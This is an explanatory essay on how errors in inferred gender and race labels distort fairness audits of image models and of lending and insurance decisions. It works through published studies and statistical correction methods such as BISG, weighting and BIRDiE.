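Suppose an image model is given prompts for two occupations and, where gender is visible, draws equal numbers of women and men for each. Gender is unclear in 10% of the first prompt's pictures and 40% of the second's, because the figure faces away or wears heavy gear. The labeller is always right about the clear figures and calls 90% of the unclear ones male. The measured share of women is then 46% for the first prompt (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10%) and 34% for the second (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%). The auditor would report a 12-point gap between the occupations that comes entirely from how the labeller handles unclear figures.

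More generally, let $u$ be the share of unclear figures, $r$ the share of those that the labeller calls women, and $p$ the share of women among the clear figures. Then

$$m = (1-u)\,p + u\,r$$

and the measured share is off by $u(r-p)$. Both $u$ and $r$ can differ from one prompt to the next.

Correcting the results with the same accuracies for both prompts widens the false gap in the example. Suppose the auditor asked for women in half of the pictures, and so counts half of the unclear figures as women. Across both prompts, a quarter of the figures are unclear, so the labeller labels 77.5% of the women and 97.5% of the men correctly. The correction then raises the share of women from 46% to 58% for one prompt and from 34% to 42% for the other. The average of the two prompts is now right, but the false gap has grown from 12 points to 16.

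### Cues besides the face

Ordinary photographs give a labeller many cues besides the face. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained classifiers to tell pictures of women from pictures of men after hiding parts of each picture. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random picture of a woman as more female than a random picture of a man, so guessing gives 50%. On COCO, a widely used photo collection, the score was 93.4% with the whole picture and 70.8% with a rectangle completely covering the person. A classifier given only the average red, green and blue values of each picture scored 58.0%, probably because many of the men were on grassy sports fields.

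Removing the background while keeping the person hardly changed the score, which was 92.7%. The setting therefore probably matters most when the person is hard to see.

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, found that a list of the objects in a picture was enough to predict gender 71% to 81% of the time in four data sets. They also showed that the setting affects vision-language models' answers. When they blurred the background of one picture, LLaVA-1.5 changed its answer to "Can this person become a salesperson?" from no to yes. Because the question is about a job, this is only indirect evidence about gender labels.

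Cropping out the setting, as Girrbach and colleagues did, still leaves clothes and hair in the picture. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) tested IBM's Watson classifier, which correctly classified 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. If half the people an image model drew for each of two occupations were dark-skinned women, with long hair in one occupation and short hair in the other, the measured shares of women would differ by 8.5 points. FairFace may have a similar weakness. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021), longer hair or less facial hair moved its decision towards "female", although this was a demonstration on a few faces.

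Audits that take gender from a caption have the same problem. *ProText* (2026) reports that language models working on texts without gendered pronouns added "she" for nurses and "he" for doctors. Their error rate was under 5% when the text did contain gendered pronouns. Models also make errors when a picture shows several people. In *VisoGender* (2023), models that had to match a pronoun to the right person did little better than chance when the picture showed two people, such as a doctor and a patient, whose apparent genders differed.

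### Guesses about faceless workers

The usual accuracy tests contain few unclear figures, so they show little about how accurately models label them. In *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), every model matched human gender labels more than 94% of the time, but most of the pictures showed gender clearly.

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji tested models on pictures where the person's gender is unclear. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate over 800 pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations. A human annotator checked them all and discarded any with visible signs of gender. The researchers then gave four small open vision-language models two prompts for each picture: "Describe what this person is doing" and "If you had to guess,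 is this person male or female?"

Three of the models almost never mentioned gender in their descriptions. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and usually described the person as male, as with 80% of delivery drivers and 57% of cleaners. The forced guesses were very different. The table shows how often each model guessed "male" for nine of the occupations.

| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
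|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

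These figures have no visible gender, so no guess is right or wrong, but an audit would count each guess as a man or a woman. Suppose that in every occupation, 30% of an image model's figures are unclear and half of the clear ones are women. With Qwen2-VL as the labeller, the measured share of women would be 55% for nurses, 39% for hairdressers and 35% for construction workers. The auditor would conclude that the image model stereotypes nurses and construction workers, and would also find unexpectedly few female hairdressers.

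The wording of the question also affects the labels. LLaVA described 27% of the hairdressers as women when it could describe them freely, but guessed "female" for only 3% when it had to choose. It therefore gave contradictory labels to at least 24% of the pictures.

Some of the figures may not be neutral. Only one annotator screened the pictures, and could have missed a build or posture that most viewers would associate with men. Asking a group of people to guess each figure's gender, without letting them answer "unsure", would show how much of the male default comes from the pictures. The pictures probably don't explain all of it, because a florist's apron and a crate of flowers give no obvious reason to guess "male" in more than 80% of cases.

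### What happens inside the models

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that the models do associate florists and hairdressers with women, but that later stages of processing filter the association out. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, which the network updates layer by layer. At each layer, the researchers projected a patch's numbers into the space where the model represents words. They then found the 20 nearest words from a list of 21 female terms, such as "mother", and 21 male terms, such as "father". The patch's score is

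$$\text{LALS} = \frac{n_{\text{female}} - n_{\text{male}}}{20}$$

so 14 female and 6 male neighbours give +0.4. A picture's score is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction.

The score seems to measure something real. Shuffling the male and female tags on the words removed 98% of the signal. A separate classifier, trained on pictures with visible gender, gave results on the pictures where gender was unclear that correlated only moderately with the scores (0.52, or about a quarter of the variation in common).

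The scores lean male in every layer for firefighters and construction workers, and female in every layer for nurses and makeup artists. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, they lean female in the middle layers and then fall steeply, sometimes ending on the male side. The researchers never found the reverse, where a male association faded and the model then answered "female". A milder fall also appeared in a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning, which suggests that it starts in the original training.

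Marin-Llobet and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the middle layers affect the answer. In the first, they removed a "gender direction" from the patches at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL. "Female" guesses fell from 13 of 20 pictures to 6 for nurses, but by only two of 20 for librarians. In the second, they added a female direction to the middle layers for occupations that the model usually called male. As they made the addition stronger, "female" guesses rose from about 22% to 100%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect.

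This is good evidence that the models pick up female associations from the pictures and that these influence the guess. The evidence that the models suppress these associations is weaker. A model generates its answer at the last position in the text, which has already drawn on the patches in earlier layers, so the patches' scores after the final layer cannot change the answer. Models that default to "male" unless the female signal is strong would make the same guesses without suppressing anything. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the mechanism or tested how much the scores depend on their projection method. Their check on real photographs used only ten pictures per group.

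The forced guesses would distort a count whether or not suppression is the right explanation. The test of clothing colour is more useful to auditors. A pink hat roughly halved the male score of construction workers, and nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female score of nurses in blue. The test measured internal scores, not labels, but it gives a reason to worry about labels for unclear figures when an image model shows one group in pink and another in blue.

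### Unhappy women

The error rate can vary just as much when the face is in full view. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), Doh, Gulati and colleagues generated 26,400 faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "Front photo of a happy Black woman". They cropped each picture to the face and ran three gender classifiers on it. On faces from the older version, DeepFace labelled 68.7% of the happy women correctly but only 11.3% of the unhappy ones. It labelled at least 98.5% of the men correctly for every adjective.

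If half the people an image model drew for each adjective were women, DeepFace would label about 35% of the happy faces and 6% of the unhappy ones as women. An auditor could easily conclude, wrongly, that the image model links unhappiness with men.

The reference labels come from the prompts, which image models do not always follow. In a manual check for *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023), Stable Diffusion failed to draw a man on request in up to 4% of pictures, depending on the race in the prompt. Some of the unhappy "women" may have looked like men, but most of the difference must come from DeepFace. FairFace labelled 91.3% of the same faces as women, so its labels must have differed from DeepFace's on at least 80% of them. FairFace also labelled nearly all the men correctly, so it does not simply label everyone a woman.

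An overall accuracy figure can hide these errors. Wei and colleagues compared the same three classifiers on real photographs from the Chicago Face Database and on 40,000 generated faces. For the generated faces, they again checked the classifiers' labels against the prompts.

| Label | Pictures | DeepFace | InsightFace | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Photographs | 81.5% | 86.7% | 97.0% |
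| Gender | Generated | 81.3% | 77.5% | 99.2% |
| Race (four groups) | Photographs | 79.7% | – | 90.0% |
| Race (four groups) | Generated | 80.2% | – | 87.9% |

InsightFace's gender accuracy fell by nine points on generated faces. DeepFace's overall accuracy hardly changed, but an auditor who checked only that figure would miss the model's errors on unhappy women.

### When a disparity is too large to be labelling error

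A large skew in an audit's results doesn't rule out labelling error as the cause, although auditors often cite the size of their results as a defence. Gupta and Brown did so with their finding of 76.4% men. They used DeepFace, which Doh and colleagues found missed about half of the women in faces that the older Stable Diffusion drew without any adjective. At that rate, an even split would look 75% male. Gupta and Brown's better defence is their check of 50 pictures, in which DeepFace was right 48 times. If the true split had been even and DeepFace had missed half of the women, it would have been right only about 37 times.

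Wei and colleagues make the argument from size more carefully, for faces from eight image models labelled by FairFace. It has three steps:

1. The faces differ greatly from the world's population. On race, the total variation distance runs from 0.23 to 0.81.
2. If the faces really matched the population, FairFace would have to mislabel at least as large a share of them to produce that distance.
3. FairFace makes far fewer mistakes than that.

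The second step is simple arithmetic, so the result depends on the third. FairFace got race wrong for about 12% of the generated test faces. That error rate cannot explain the distance of 0.81 for the image model Proteus, so Proteus is biased beyond reasonable doubt. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, both at 0.23, the same error rate would allow a true distance anywhere from 0.11 to 0.35. Both still misrepresent the world's population, but we can't tell from these figures whether either is closer to it than FLUX, at 0.24. FairFace got age wrong about 29% of the time. The smallest age distance is 0.40, so a skew would remain even if every error had exaggerated it.

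The 12% and 29% may be too low for the audit itself. The test prompts named a group, as in "a young Asian female", and may have produced more typical faces than the audit's prompt for "a person". Wei and colleagues also rely heavily on the finding that FairFace rarely confuses Asian with White faces. That doesn't show how well it separates Latino from White faces, which they admit sometimes look alike.

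Their main finding is that prompts for sad, fearful, angry or disgusted people produced more faces that FairFace labelled male and White. This comparison also depends on FairFace's errors staying the same from one emotion to the next. They found that FairFace correctly labelled at least 97% of women under every emotion. But that figure pools eight image models, and for one of them, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Doh and colleagues found accuracy as low as 88.7% on women generated with one negative adjective. Even mislabelling 11% of the women as men would add only about five points to the male share, which rose from 58% under the neutral prompt to 74% for sad faces. The rise is therefore real, but the order of sadness (73.9% male) and fear (73.3%) is uncertain.

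FairFace's accuracy on race varies modestly with the emotion shown. It recognised 70% of White faces under happiness and 80% under disgust. This difference raises the White count for disgust relative to happiness, although Wei and colleagues take it as a sign that FairFace does not inflate the White count for negative emotions. If 60% of the faces were White under both emotions, the extra White faces recognised under disgust would add six percentage points to the White share. That is far too little to explain the rise in the White share from 49.0% for neutral faces to 81.4% for disgusted ones.

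### The attractiveness result

The argument is least convincing for attractiveness. Wei and colleagues combined four classifiers to rate each face low, medium or high. The combined classifier rated 3.4% of neutral faces "low", compared with 17.3% of angry faces and 46% of disgusted ones. On photographs with human ratings, it was wrong about 22.7% of women and 9.3% of men. Among people whom humans had rated medium, it rated 13.6% of women and 8.9% of men "low".

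Those errors are about as large as the 13.9-point rise under anger. Wei and colleagues reply that a constant error cancels out when they compare each emotion with the neutral prompt. But the error rates cannot be constant across these pictures. About 80% of the neutral faces were rated "medium", and if the classifier had wrongly rated even 8.9% of such faces "low", about 7% of the neutral faces would have been rated "low", twice the actual share. Their test on generated faces compared "very attractive" with "plain-looking" people and did not vary the emotion, so the classifier's error rate on angry faces is unknown.

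Changing the expression in the prompt also changed the ages of the people pictured. Middle-aged faces (40 to 59) made up 7.5% of the neutral pictures and 53.8% of the angry ones, and the classifier got 24% of middle-aged faces wrong, compared with 8% of young ones. Among neutral faces, it rated 18.1% of the middle-aged and 2.4% of the young "low". At those rates, the change in age alone would raise the "low" share to about 11%, which would account for more than half of the reported increase. Comparing with a neutral prompt therefore doesn't cancel errors that depend on age, because the ages differ between the two sets of pictures.

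Wei and colleagues also report that disgust increased the "low" share by 9.1 points more for women than for men. The classifier errors that affect the "low" count are more common for women, so they could have contributed to this difference. Wei and colleagues argue that the errors work against the result, because the classifier rates medium women too high more often than too low. But as their own supplement notes, wrongly rating a medium woman as high doesn't change the "low" count. They fairly call the comparison "indicative rather than definitive". The rise to 46% under disgust is much harder to attribute to error, although a test of the classifier on disgusted faces would be stronger evidence than the size of the rise.

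Small differences often decide whether a new model counts as an improvement, and their size can't rule out labelling error either. Suppose a developer updates an image model so that it shows workers closer to the camera, and the share of unclear figures falls from 40% to 10%. With the labeller from the first example, the measured share of women would rise from 34% to 46%, even though women make up half of the clearly visible workers both before and after the update.

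## Estimating gaps between groups when membership is inferred

Audits of lending, insurance and hiring models compare outcomes for real people, such as the shares of Black and White applicants who get a loan. When a labeller puts someone in the wrong group, the audit counts that person's outcome in the wrong group too. The auditor therefore needs to know how many people the labeller misplaces and whether those people did better or worse than the rest of their group.

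### Why auditors infer race

For credit cards, car loans and student loans, US lenders and regulators usually have to infer applicants' race, mainly because Regulation B generally bans lenders from asking about it. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the same law that forbids lenders to discriminate by race. Mortgages are the exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to collect and report race. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, note that a lender may invite applicants to state their race voluntarily, provided that the answer cannot affect the decision and the lender uses it only to check its own compliance.

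Elsewhere the obstacle can be practical. Health plans lack race data on most of their members, partly because collecting it is expensive and partly because people fear discrimination if they answer, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019).

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, used inferred race in its 2013 case against the car-loan lender Ally, which settled for $98 million. The case was controversial, partly because tests on mortgage data, which include applicants' reported race, had found that using inferred race tended to exaggerate gaps between racial groups.

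### How one accuracy figure can give very different gaps

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B, and approves 80% of group A's and 60% of group B's. The true gap in approval rates is 20 percentage points. A labeller wrongly assigns 100 members of each group to the other group.

If the labelling errors are unrelated to approval, 80 of the 100 mislabelled A members got a loan, as did 60 of the 100 mislabelled B members. The people labelled A are then 900 A members with 720 approvals and 100 B members with 60, so their approval rate is 78%. The rate for people labelled B is 62%, so the measured gap is 16 points, while the true gap is 20.

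But a labeller that relies on addresses may misplace mostly the B members who live in rich areas and the A members who live in poor ones. If 90 of the 100 misplaced B members were approved and 60 of the 100 misplaced A members were denied, the gap grows to 30 points. If the lender instead denied all the misplaced B members and approved all the misplaced A members, the gap disappears.

| Approved among the misplaced | Approved, labelled A | Approved, labelled B | Measured gap |
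|---|---|---|---|
| 80 from A, 60 from B | 78% | 62% | 16 points |
| 40 from A, 90 from B | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| 100 from A, none from B | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

The labeller is 90% accurate in every row, overall and for each group. Even a full confusion matrix would be the same in all three rows, because it doesn't include who got a loan.

When the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the shrinkage follows a simple rule. The measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by

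$$P(A \mid \text{labelled } A) + P(B \mid \text{labelled } B) - 1$$

which is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 in the example. These are not the per-group accuracies. They are the shares of each labelled group who really belong there, and they depend on the sizes of the groups. If there were 9,000 A members and 1,000 B members, a labeller that misplaced 10% of each would add 900 A members to the 900 B members it got right. Half the people labelled B would belong to A, and the 20-point gap would appear as less than 10. Gaps for small minorities are therefore especially easy to understate.

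### BISG

The standard tool for inferring race in these audits is BISG (Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding), the method behind the name-based tool WRU. It combines two ingredients from the census. For each racial group $k$, $a_k$ is the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to that group, and $b_k$ is the share of the group's members who live in the applicant's area. The probability that the applicant belongs to group $j$ is then

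$$\frac{a_j\,b_j}{\sum_k a_k\,b_k}$$

The denominator adds up the products for all the groups, so that the probabilities sum to one.

In a simplified example, a country has only Black and White residents, and 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 20 in every 100,000 of the country's Black residents and 5 in every 100,000 of its White residents. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood rate gives 0.4 × 20 = 8 for Black and 0.6 × 5 = 3 for White. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 8/(8 + 3), or 73%, up from 40% based on the surname alone.

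Multiplying the surname and address probabilities is correct only if surname and address are independent within each race, so that knowing a Black person's surname, for example, doesn't help predict where that person lives. This assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other. It also fails for broad racial categories. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an Asian American named Gupta, who is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

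Despite this, researchers have generally found BISG's probabilities to be well calibrated, meaning that of the people it gives a 73% probability of being Black, about 73% are Black. But well-calibrated probabilities can still produce a wrong estimate of the gap between groups.

### Thresholds and weights

An auditor can use a 73% probability that an applicant is Black in two common ways. In a thresholded estimate, the auditor labels the applicant Black if the probability exceeds a cut-off, and leaves out applicants who don't reach the cut-off for any group. In a weighted estimate, the auditor counts the applicant as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a White one.

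Chen and colleagues worked out when each goes wrong, and illustrated the problem with a town of two neighbourhoods. Of every 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood, 70 belong to group A and 30 to group B. In the poor one, the numbers are reversed. The auditor knows only the addresses. The table compares three lending policies, of which the first two are theirs:

1. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one.
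2. In the rich neighbourhood, the lender approves 70% of A members and 80% of B members. In the poor one, it approves 20% and 30%.
3. The lender uses the same rates as in policy 2, but with the groups swapped, so that A members do better than their B neighbours.

| Policy | True gap | Thresholded at 50% | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| 2 | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
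| 3 | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |

The threshold labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B. The estimated gap is therefore the gap between neighbourhoods, which is much larger than the gap between groups under all three policies.

The weighted estimate is right under policy 1, where neighbours get the same treatment whatever their group. Chen and colleagues prove that its error for group $u$ approaches

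$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{1}\{A=u\},\,Y \mid Z)\right]}{P(A=u)}$$

as the number of applicants grows. Here $A$ is the applicant's group, $Y$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, and $Z$ is what the labeller sees, in this case the address. The covariance is positive when members of $u$ get more loans than other people at the same kind of address. Under policy 3 it is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021 for group A in both neighbourhoods. Since A members are half of all applicants, their approval rate comes out 4.2 points too low, and B's comes out 4.2 points too high. This is an awkward property for an audit. If a lender treats a minority worse than neighbours with similar names, the weighted estimate hides part of the difference.

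Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that included applicants' self-reported race. The public records omit surnames, so they inferred race from the census tract alone. Thresholding overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Black and Hispanic applicants who lived where their own group was concentrated were less likely to get a loan than those who lived elsewhere, and thresholding labels people Black or Hispanic only in those areas.

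Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%. The 50% cut-off did better only because two opposite errors partly cancelled each other, and Chen and colleagues warn against relying on this cancellation.

Weighting also seems to understate gaps when the auditor has surnames. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) cites a study of small-business loan applications on the online marketplace Lendio. The estimated gap in approval rates was 1.4 percentage points with weighted BISG and 2.3 with race probabilities based on images. Neither estimate uses self-reported race, so the second is not necessarily correct.

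### How much the data alone can establish

Kallus and colleagues study what an auditor can conclude without assuming anything about how race and approval are related at a given address. The auditor has one data set with addresses and loan decisions and another with addresses and race, but can't match individuals between them. Usually, many different gaps in approval rates between racial groups fit both data sets equally well.

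Under Policy 2, the range is wide. In the rich neighbourhood, 73 of 100 applicants got a loan. The auditor knows that 70 of the 100 belong to A, but not which ones. Only 30 belong to B, so between 43 and 70 of the successful applicants must be A members. In the poor neighbourhood, 27 applicants got a loan, and anywhere from none to all of them could be A members. Of the 100 loans in total, between 43 and 97 went to the 100 A members, which leaves between 57 and 3 for the 100 B members. The gap could therefore be anything from 14 points in B's favour to 94 points in A's. The true figure of 10 is within this range, but more applications from the same two neighbourhoods would not narrow it.

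Better clues would narrow the range of possible gaps. Kallus and colleagues prove that it shrinks to a single value if the clues perfectly predict either the group or the outcome. Under policy 1, the address fully determines who gets a loan, so the only possible gap is 40 points. In a study of drug dosing, genetic data predicted race so well that the ranges were small.

The mortgage data gave much less encouraging results. Kallus and colleagues inferred race in 14,903 applications from the applicant's county, income or both. The resulting ranges contained the true gaps but were too wide to rule out a gap of zero. County and income are weak clues to race, so a lender with surnames and exact addresses should get a narrower range. Still, Kallus and colleagues consider any single figure spurious unless the auditor can defend an extra assumption. That seems a fair standard for the more precise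 methods, each of which relies on such an assumption.

### Inferred race in insurance regressions

Insurance regulators have started to consider tests based on inferred race. Colorado passed a law in 2021 that forbids insurers to discriminate unfairly through outside consumer data or algorithms. In September 2023, its insurance division published a draft rule under which life insurers would infer applicants' race with BIFSG, a version of BISG that also uses first names. Insurers would then use regression to test whether approvals and premiums differ by race after adjusting for policy type, the amount insured, age, gender and tobacco use. A statistically significant difference above a set size would lead to further tests of the individual data sources. An industry group proposed a more flexible alternative in June 2024. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker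 and Huang, 2026) still describes the Colorado framework as a draft.

New York's July 2024 guidance encourages insurers to measure differences between groups but prescribes no particular method. Insurers are not expected to collect more data on race to do this, and they may use group membership "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies".

Xin and colleagues examined what happens when inferred race goes into such a regression. With reported race, the coefficient for a group is its average difference in premium from a baseline group, usually White people, after any adjustments. With inferred race, each labelled group contains people from several true groups. If $\beta_k$ is the true effect for group $k$, $n_{k \to j}$ is the number of its members labelled $j$, and $\tilde{n}_j$ is everyone labelled $j$, then the expected figure for label $j$ is

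$$\tilde{\beta}_j = \frac{\sum_k n_{k \to j}\,\beta_k}{\tilde{n}_j}$$

In other words, the coefficient for "Black" becomes a weighted average of the effects for everyone the labeller called Black.

They tested this on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They assigned each voter the average monthly car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in that voter's ZIP code. The table shows how much higher each group's premiums were than White voters', in dollars a month. The adjusted figures allow for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment.

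| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | Inferred race | Reported, adjusted | Inferred, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

For the "mixing alone" column, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's reported group, which removes any link between premiums and labelling errors within a group. Of the people labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% White, so their average was $2.08 above the true White average. Of those labelled White, 14% belonged to other groups, mostly Black, which raised their average $0.37 above the true White average. The estimated gap between Black and White voters is therefore the $1.71 in the table, about a third less than the true gap of $2.66.

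With the actual premiums, the estimate for Black voters was too high instead, at $3.42. The labeller and the premiums both depend on ZIP code. In ZIP codes with an above-average share of Black voters, premiums were higher than race alone would predict, and the labeller was more likely to label people Black. The label therefore partly identified people who lived in places with high premiums, much as the threshold did in the two-neighbourhood town. After adjusting for the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the estimate for Black voters was still 31% too high.

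The error may be a different size in an insurer's own records. In these data, premiums for drivers of the same age group and gender vary only with where they live. Real premiums also depend on driving history and other individual facts, which could weaken the link between premiums and labelling errors. But the test shows that a regression on inferred race can exaggerate a gap as well as shrink it. Under a rule like Colorado's draft, an insurer close to the limit could pass or fail because of the labeller. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such tests as a diagnostic tool, not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

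### Combining several weak labellers

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* that auditors can measure gaps accurately with inaccurate labellers, and should prefer them because a label that is often wrong reveals little about any one person.

The method needs three labellers, who can produce eight patterns of labels when there are two groups, from AAA to BBB. The frequencies of these patterns add up to one, so seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns, which are the true share of group A and two error rates for each labeller. The auditor can therefore solve for the error rates without knowing anyone's true group, and then use them to correct the gap. Solving separately for approved and denied applicants also allows for errors that depend on the outcome.

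The method requires that each labeller do better than chance and that, within each true group, the labellers' errors be independent of one another. Zhu and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold exactly, the corrected gap is exact, given enough data.

A test of the correction used the COMPAS data about defendants and three tools that guess race from names, which are right 69% of the time on average. The true gap between Black and other defendants in predicted reoffending was about 20 points. Using the inferred labels directly gave errors of 41% to 51% of the true gap, depending on the prediction model, and weighting gave errors of 58% to 67%. The correction reduced the errors to between 11% and 31%, or roughly two to six points.

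A test on photographs of celebrities gave more mixed results. When Zhu and colleagues added noise to a gender classifier until it was only 58% accurate, the correction reduced the error from 78% to 9%. But when the classifier was 82% accurate, the same version of the correction increased the error from 7% to 21%. The noise was also independent by design, which favours the method.

Real labellers may not be so independent. Three tools trained on similar lists of names will probably all label a Black man named Smith as White. If three labellers always made the same mistakes, they would agree on everyone, and the equations would imply that all three were perfect. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing labellers trained on different data and running a statistical test of independence. However, good labellers also agree when they are right, so a test without true labels cannot easily distinguish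 shared errors from shared correct answers.

### Using the outcome as a clue to race

Weighting fails because BISG calculates its probabilities without using the outcome. Under policy 3, an applicant from the rich neighbourhood has a 70% chance of belonging to A, but A members make up 56 of the 77 successful applicants there, or 72.7%. If the auditor weights successful applicants by 72.7% in the rich neighbourhood and by the corresponding 39.1% in the poor one, the estimated approval rate for A is the correct 65%.

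*Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into two methods. The first updates census figures with data on people whose race, address and outcome are known. The second trains a model to predict race from BISG's probabilities, the outcome and other information, such as income. The second method was tested on 1.46 million mortgage applications from five eastern states. Its estimates of approval rates were close to the true rates for all four racial groups, while the standard method's estimates were especially inaccurate for Black and Hispanic applicants. On North Carolina voter records, the first method's estimates of party membership were close to the true figures for each racial group.

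However, both methods need some people from the same setting whose race is known. In the mortgage test, 70% of the applications were used for training, or about a million people with known race. An auditor with a random sample of that size could calculate the gap directly, without inferring anyone's race. It would be more useful to test the methods with a few hundred or a few thousand known cases. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues suggest that a company could collect this data from customers after making its decisions.

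### BIRDiE

BIRDiE, the method McCartan and colleagues developed, does not require knowing anyone's race, but it requires an extra assumption that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same area and share any other recorded traits. For example, White applicants named Smith and White applicants named Thomas in the same area would have to be equally likely to get a loan.

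Differences between surnames then reveal differences between races. Suppose that in one neighbourhood, 80% of applicants with a certain surname are White and 20% are Black, and 76% of them get a loan. For a second surname, 30% are White, 70% are Black and 66% get a loan. If $w$ and $b$ are the approval rates for White and Black applicants, then

$$0.8w + 0.2b = 0.76, \qquad 0.3w + 0.7b = 0.66$$

and the only solution is $w = 80\%$ and $b = 60\%$. With equal numbers of applicants for each surname, weighting would have put this 20-point gap at about 5 points.

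Real data contain thousands of surnames and only a few racial groups, so there are far more equations than unknowns. BIRDiE fits these equations with a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0% and 100% and can use data from other areas when an area has few applicants. On North Carolina's voter file, it removed most of the error that resulted from weighting. McCartan and colleagues also applied it to US tax records and found that Black and Hispanic filers were much less likely than White and Asian filers to claim the mortgage interest deduction.

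Fisher and colleagues, of the firm Stratyfy, propose a simpler version, an ordinary regression of approval on the race probabilities. The probabilities can be based on surnames alone, which makes the estimate less precise but avoids errors that arise when outcomes depend on neighbourhood. In a partly simulated test based on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, their approach cut the typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. Some of that gain came from better starting probabilities, which took income into account, rather than from the regression. Public mortgage records have no surnames, so the test presumably had to simulate them, and if it drew them by race alone, the key assumption was guaranteed to hold.

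The choice between BIRDiE and weighting depends on how the decision was made. Weighting is right if race makes no difference to the decision among people with the same name, address and any other information used to predict race. That could hold for a manager who reads job applications on paper and reacts only to the names and addresses, or for an algorithm whose inputs are all used in the race prediction. BIRDiE would be the wrong choice for the manager, because the name affects the outcome. BIRDiE is more plausible for a lender that ignores names but uses credit histories, which differ by race in ways that names and addresses do not capture.

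Broad racial categories can also violate BIRDiE's assumption. A surname can suggest whether an Asian applicant's family came from India or Vietnam, and approval rates may differ between the two groups. An auditor cannot check the assumption from the loan data, which don't record race, but can add each surname's probable country of origin to the model and run it again. If the estimated gap changes a lot, the original estimate partly reflected differences within the racial groups.

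## Refusals, unclear images and other missing labels

BISG can give almost every applicant a set of race probabilities, but many labellers leave some cases with no label. A face classifier may find no face in a picture, or a surname may be missing from the census list. A language model may answer "unknown" or refuse to guess anyone's race. Auditors often drop these cases and calculate their results from the rest, which is safe only if the missing cases resemble the others.

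### Coverage, accuracy and total accuracy

Coverage is the share of cases that get a usable label. Accuracy among labelled cases is the share of those labels that are right. Multiplying the two gives total accuracy, the chance that a randomly chosen case gets the right label. In the North Carolina voter test by Pipal and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 50.5% of the voters and was right about 89.3% of those, so its total accuracy was 45.1%. An auditor who saw only the 89.3% would probably choose Haiku over a tool that labels everyone and has a total accuracy of 78.5%.

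A label for every image doesn't always mean that the tool found a face in every image. Gupta and Brown state that all their pictures had detectable faces, but they ran DeepFace with a setting that makes it return a label whether or not it finds a face, so the complete set of labels is not evidence of this.

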